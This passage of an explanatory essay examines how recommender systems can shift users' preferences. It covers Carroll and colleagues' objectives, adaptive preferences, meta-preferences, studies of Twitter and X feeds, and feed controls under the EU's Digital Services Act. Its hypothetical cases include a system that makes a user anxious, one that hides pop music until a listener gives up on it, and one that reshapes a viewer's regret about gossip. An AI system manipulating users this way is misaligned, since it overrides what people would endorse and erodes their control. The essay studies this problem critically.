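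Judging the result by the user's original preferences can also let through a change that makes the user feel worse. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a man called Charlie always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims for. He wants to drink two units but drinks one, and he scores this at −1. A system could make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. The original Charlie would score that at 0, but the anxious Charlie scores it at −5.

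Carroll and colleagues list making Charlie anxious as the best policy under their rule, and mark it as hard to assess. The policy passes because each version of Charlie compares only what Charlie drinks. The anxious version is just as anxious in either case and would be even more disappointed with one unit than with two. No version's score includes the harm of turning the original Charlie into the anxious one. The rule therefore guarantees only that no version would rather have had no system, not that Charlie feels no worse.

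### Is doing nothing so bad?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their evidence for the risk of unwanted influence is good, because one counterexample is enough to show that an objective can fail, and the examples of Bob and Derek include one for most of the eight. But the examples are small and invented, so they don't show how often each objective would fail on a real platform, or which would do the least harm.

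The argument that the constrained objective is too cautious is less developed. Carroll and colleagues label each policy by whether it seems acceptable to them, and note that readers may object. Under this objective, the best policy is to show ordinary news in the clickbait example and to do nothing in the other four. They label these policies desirable in three examples and roughly desirable in the other two, so none of the examples shows clear harm from caution. They argue instead that some services, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots, exist to change people and would be pointless under a rule that forbids this.

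A recommender that only suggests things might reasonably make suggestions less often. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) sets out formal conditions under which a system should make more conservative recommendations or none at all. Withholding recommendations is realistic for an app that suggests outings, but less so for a video feed, which has to show something.

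The natural-shifts, constrained and veto objectives all compare the system with its absence, but it isn't clear what absence means for a feed. Without the recommender, a platform could show random posts, posts in chronological order or a blank page. Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news as the baseline in their clickbait example and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. The choice can matter a great deal, because a recommender could leave every version of a user better off than a random feed full of spam would and still serve her badly.

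Carroll and colleagues don't take their result as a reason to give up. People help friends whose wishes change, usually in acceptable ways, without a theory of which wishes count. Similarly, people still hold elections despite proofs that no system of combining preferences is perfect. But a friend can take into account that Bob is being misled and Diana is just tired. A recommender that serves millions of people based on their clicks has much less information about each person.

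### Judging the change instead

Before choosing which version of a user should judge the result, a designer has to know whether the user's preferences have changed. If someone rates the same programme 3 in January and 4 in March, her taste may have changed, or she may be inconsistent. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises this problem for systems that learn from people's moral judgements. It criticises the use of a single snapshot and argues that data collected over time can show whether and how people's preferences change. Recommenders have plenty of such data, but their own choices have influenced all of it.

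Preferences can also shift across a whole society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) says that values change through cultural drift, from one generation to the next and sometimes abruptly. It criticises personalised assistants for aiming at the preferences they currently infer, which leaves no room for changes in the user or in society. A system that judged results by everyone's initial preferences would have the same fault on a larger scale, because it could hold back a change people were making together.

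Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject the search for the right moment at which to measure a user's preferences. They argue that even at one moment a person has several layers of preferences, from immediate wants and practical goals to a sense of identity and general values. A viewer may want another clip, want to be asleep by eleven and think of herself as someone who reads in the evenings. Choosing the January version of her as the judge doesn't settle which of these should count.

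Kanwal and Tran also argue that people partly form their preferences by choosing, using tools and answering questions. Asking a user what she wants can therefore change what she wants, so no service can entirely avoid influencing its users. They note that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose. They propose judging how preferences develop. The process should be coherent, rest on sound knowledge and keep manipulation within limits. It should also leave the user better able to act under uncertainty, and she should endorse it on reflection.

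These standards would separate some cases that a formula can't separate by only adding up scores. Bob's conversion presumably fails because it rests on false claims, while a growing taste for drama could meet every standard. But the standards can conflict, and someone has to apply them. A conspiracy theorist's preferences, for example, may be very coherent even though they rest on false claims. Reflective endorsement also brings back the original problem, since Bob might reject his conversion if he reflects before it and approve if he reflects afterwards.

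## Which changes would users endorse, and can a system find out?

Ana and Beth both listened to pop in January, and by June both usually picked jazz. Ana's music service mixed some jazz into her playlists, and she gradually learned to follow what the players were doing. She could still find pop whenever she wanted it. Beth's service put pop so far down the screen that she got tired of looking for it and settled for jazz. Their listening records could be identical, but most people would say that Ana learned to like jazz and that Beth gave up on pop because the service made it hard to find.

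### Learning or settling

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster argues that it matters how a preference formed. The fox in the fable can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if, like the fox's, it has been adjusted to what a person can get by a process she doesn't control or notice. He distinguishes this from learning through experience and from deliberately training oneself to want something else.

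Beth's preference for jazz looks adaptive, which the service could check by putting pop back on her first screen. If she returned to pop, she had been choosing jazz because pop was hard to reach. She may have come to like jazz, however that began, if she stayed with it. Elster treats this kind of reversal as one way to tell adaptive preferences from learned ones.

But unnoticed influence is a normal part of how tastes form. The people in the polygon experiment came to prefer shapes they couldn't recognise, which seems harmless. Beth's case is troubling mainly because the service hid the alternative.

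Another approach is to ask people beforehand whether they want to change. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why that question can be hard to answer. Some experiences, such as having a child, teach people something they couldn't have known in advance and also change what they care about. People therefore can't choose in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and comparing how much they would like it. Paul suggests they can instead ask themselves whether they want to discover who they would become.

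In January, Ana can't know how jazz sounds to someone who has listened to it for months. But she can say whether she would like to find out, and she risks little because she can stop after one album. A feed that might change her politics over a year is closer to Paul's cases, because by the time she had to decide whether to stop, she might no longer hold the views she had when she agreed to it.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to decide despite such changes. A person gives weights to the values of her past, present and future selves, and picks the option with the highest weighted total. Suppose Ana scores an evening of jazz at 3 and an evening of pop at 6 in January, but scores them at 8 and 5 after learning to like jazz. With equal weights, both average 5.5. The method favors jazz if she gives slightly more weight to her later self, and pop if she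 gives slightly more to her earlier one.

The result depends entirely on the weights, and Pettigrew writes about people who set their own. A service that set Ana's weights could favour whichever self listened more. The scores also don't show how she got from one set to the other, so if Beth gave the same scores, the formula would treat her and Ana alike.

### Preferences about preferences

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, or about how they may change. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure may enjoy a film but wish she didn't, and someone else may dislike exercise and dislike that about himself. Clicks don't record how a taste formed, whether someone wanted to explore it, or how much weight they give to their future self. Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*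 that a recommender has to learn these things in some other way.

People can also have preferences about their future tastes. Someone who dislikes mushrooms, for example, may want to enjoy them because they feel they are missing out. A guilty pleasure is different, since a person may be embarrassed by a taste without wanting to lose it. People also care about what causes their tastes to change. They usually welcome a change that comes from knowledge or experience they sought out, and object if somebody else engineers it without their permission.

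This is why Ashton and Franklin reject solutions that consider only whether the recommender caused a change. They call Carroll and colleagues' penalty for unwanted preference shifts promising, but criticise its use of random menus to define natural shifts. If Ana is glad that the service introduced her to jazz, a penalty for moving her preferences off their natural course would discourage a change she welcomes.

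They propose that before making a recommendation, the system tell the user how it might change her preferences and ask for her consent. Film classifications similarly warn people about a film's content before they watch it. The system could also show her the preferences it has inferred, such as a love of 1970s musicals, and let her say whether they are right.

Users need a good forecast of how their preferences will change before they can consent to the change. The learned model in Carroll and colleagues' simulation badly underestimated the harm from the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, so a warning based on it would have been far too mild. It is also unclear when to ask for consent. A warning about each jazz track would be pointless because one track changes almost nothing, but a warning about six months of jazz would be mostly guesswork.

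Meta-preferences can change too. Ashton and Franklin think they are more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. But they accept that a recommender could change the meta-preference first. If a viewer regrets watching celebrity gossip, a service could show her clips arguing that gossip is nothing to be ashamed of until she stops regretting it, and then show her gossip with her approval. Ashton and Franklin leave open how easy this would be.

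A service could ask whether she had wanted her meta-preferences to change, but it could have influenced that answer too. This is the problem of Bob and the conspiracy theories again, one level higher. Asking about meta-preferences works best when the system has had little chance to influence the answers, such as when a user first signs up, but that is also when she knows least about what the service might introduce her to.

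### Asking about each tweet

Researchers have mostly tested whether people want the content they are shown, which is a simpler question than whether they endorse a change in their tastes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm showed people with what they said they wanted to see. These answers are stated preferences, while the preferences a recommender infers from behaviour are called revealed preferences.

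In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them and the ten newest from accounts they followed. They then rated all the tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, but for political tweets, at least, this did not mean that they were seeing more of what they wanted.

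The researchers then simulated a feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest out of about 20. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed. But the decrease in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The simulated feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side.

People may want to see their opponents criticised, in which case asking them more carefully won't make the feed less hostile. In a variation, the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

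Nobody used the simulated feed, and half of its candidate posts came from the engagement algorithm. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might find civil posts from the other side that people would like to see.

### What people would ideally read

Asking people what they would ideally want comes closer to asking about their meta-preferences. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) had 898 people rate how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained one model on these ratings to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

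In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to 42 of the articles and were recommended one of the other ten. The researchers randomly decided whether that article was picked by the actual-preference model, by the ideal-preference model or by chance. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. For example, the ideal-preference model was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the actual-preference model was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal.

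People chose to read 52 percent of the articles that matched their predicted actual preferences and 40 percent of those that matched their predicted ideal ones. Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. On a 7-point scale, people given actual-preference articles enjoyed them more (4.02 compared with 3.52), but people given ideal-preference articles felt more strongly that reading had left them better off (3.91 compared with 3.20). The ideal-preference group was slightly more inclined to use the service again (3.48 compared with 3.30).

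This is better evidence than Milli and colleagues' simulation, because people read what the systems recommended. But each person read only one article, and people may say they feel better off after reading financial advice partly because they think they should. A difference of 0.18 points in willingness to return is a weak reason for a company to accept fewer clicks. The experiment doesn't show whether people given their ideal articles for months would come to enjoy them, which is what someone who wants to like mushrooms hopes for.

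### Replying to what you oppose

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their general values instead of individual posts. They studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. A language model labelled posts for 19 values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. The researchers then ranked the values by how strongly the algorithm promoted posts that expressed them, and calculated the correlation between this ranking and each user's own, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse.

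Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among those posts, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that matched less well, with a correlation of −0.15. The table gives these figures by party, as well as the figures for posts that people responded to.

| Posts compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
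| --- | --- | --- |
| Promoted by the algorithm | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Liked by the user | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposted by the user | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Answered by the user | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If someone replies to a post because it annoys her, the algorithm may show her more such posts and she may reply to those too, which would reinforce the pattern in her data without changing her tastes.

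The study is observational, so it can't confirm this. The evidence on replies is also thin, because only 149 people produced the 961 likes, reposts and replies that the researchers could label. Replies made up 6.8 percent of responses, which would be about 65. In a replication, the algorithm's choices again conflicted with Democrats' values, but the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive, at 0.04.

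Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article about the study, goes further, stating that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts in the table suggest the opposite.

The algorithm has probably changed since then. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying that X no longer favours replies in the same way. Bier said that X had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight and that this cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data.

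A mismatch between a post and someone's values also doesn't prove that she would rather not see it. A person who values caring may reply to a cruel post for that reason, and may want to keep seeing such posts so that she can answer them. To find out whether she wants to see them, the researchers would have to ask her about the posts themselves, as Milli and colleagues did.

Some of the same researchers have built a tool that reranks a feed by values the user selects with sliders. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tested whether users could recognise the resulting feed. Users succeeded 72.6 percent of the time with one value and 61.5 percent with several, which was still better than chance. If people often can't tell whether a feed follows their instructions, they will struggle to correct it. Epstein also warned in his interview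 with 404 Media that such feeds could become echo chambers of people's existing values.

### Choosing the algorithm

A platform could let people choose between several recommenders instead of asking them about posts or values. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested whether people can judge which recommender serves them better. The 284 participants chose from lists of lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 and $10. Using lotteries let Schleef first measure each person's attitude to risk and then calculate which lotteries suited them, though choosing a lottery is very different from choosing a song.

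One algorithm put the lotteries that were best for the participant at the top. The other favoured lotteries that the participant would value but that would cost the platform little. Participants knew there were two algorithms, but not how they differed, and made ten choices with each. With the platform's algorithm, they chose lotteries worth about $0.70 less on average. They picked the top lottery 21 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent with the other algorithm, so they had evidently noticed some difference.

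They then received $1, which they could keep or spend on raising their chance of getting a particular algorithm for ten more choices. The chance started at 50 percent, and each extra percentage point cost 2 cents. On average, they paid 14 cents towards the algorithm that served them better, which raised their chance of getting it by seven percentage points. That increase is worth only about 5 cents if the better algorithm adds $0.70 to the payout.

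People therefore tended to favor the better algorithm, but how much they paid depended little on how much they gained. Their gains in payout, the time they saved and the order in which they saw the algorithms together explained only about 3 percent of the variation in what they paid. Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers, and expects real products to be harder to judge.

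The participants' attitudes to risk presumably stayed the same during the roughly 20-minute experiment. On a real platform, people judge an algorithm using tastes that it may have influenced. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, a 2026 poll, 46 percent of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26 percent prefer algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 38 percent prefer chronological feeds and 44 percent prefer algorithmic ones.

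Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) interprets this as heavy users adapting to the algorithm and even learning to appreciate it. If so, they could be like either Ana or Beth. But enjoying algorithmic feeds may instead lead people to use social media more. Age could also explain part of the difference if younger people are heavier users. In another poll, YouGov found that 51 percent of adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds, compared with 16 percent of older adults.

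An experiment that assigns feeds at random, like the one on X, could test Sky TG24's interpretation by asking people afterward which feed they want to keep. If people who had used the algorithm were more likely to want it than people who hadn't, using it had changed their preference. Researchers would still have to find out whether these people had learned what the algorithm was good for or had stopped expecting anything better.

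### When an instruction meets later behaviour

Platforms now let people describe what they want. Instagram introduced Your Algorithm in the United States in December 2025. According to Leech's *How to train your algorithm* (2026), users can see and edit a list of the topics that the system has inferred they like, much as Ashton and Franklin had suggested. Threads, another Meta platform, began testing a feature that adjusts a user's feed when she publishes a post beginning "dear algo". The change is temporary. If her profile is public, anyone can read the request, so some people may ask for what they would like others to think they read.

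In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) reports that Meta announced Facebook controls in October 2026 that let users give instructions in their own words. The instructions can change recommendations within the same session, but Meta combines them with its existing signals. TikTok lets people adjust topics and filter keywords, but acknowledges that its topic controls don't remove a subject completely.

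A user's instruction can wear off if the system treats it as just one more signal. Suppose a service scores each topic, subtracting 20 points when a user asks for less of it and adding 2 points whenever she finishes a related video. If she asks for fewer disaster videos and then finishes ten of them during a flood, she cancels her own request, though the service never told her that watching would do so. Instagram also lets users reset their recommendations, but it starts personalising again based on whatever they do next.

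Trattner argues that if a user pauses or removes a topic, it should stay that way for a stated period unless she deliberately reverses the choice. Platforms should also let her suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest, and explain what will replace it. If she only asks to see less of something, the system could still adapt to her behaviour.

She can withdraw the instruction whenever she likes, so it doesn't lock her into her earlier preferences the way a system that judges everything by her initial preferences could. Trattner's rule gives deliberate decisions priority over clicks, whichever came first. It would protect someone who keeps watching disaster videos against her own wishes, but it wouldn't help someone whose wishes had changed because of what the service showed her.

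Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, as Trattner summarises it, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If there are several ways to order a feed, users must be able to switch between them directly. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that isn't based on profiling. Neither article requires a full reset. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors do recommend permanent resets and that feedback have a lasting effect.

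A feed without profiling can still influence people, for example by showing everyone the most popular posts.

### How many people use the controls?

Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat* reports that 94 percent of regular social media users in a study by the consultancy MTM had done something to manage what algorithms showed them. This is weak evidence that people use the new controls, because managing a feed could include just unfollowing an account. MTM also advises brands, which gives it a reason to present audiences as newly selective.

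About 24 percent of the people who completed the experiment on X had been using the chronological feed beforehand. They were active users who had volunteered for a paid study, so the share among all users could be quite different. A much larger share of Americans, 46 percent, told YouGov that they prefer chronological feeds, although the two groups aren't directly comparable. Some people may prefer a chronological feed in principle but not when they use it, while others may not know they can switch or may not bother.

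The default matters more than the controls for people who never open the settings. Australia's government is moving to make feeds chronological by default, and *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes this as a possible trial for other countries. If Australians can switch the algorithm back on, the number who do will show how many want it enough to change a setting, but not how many of the rest prefer the chronological feed, because keeping it takes no effort.
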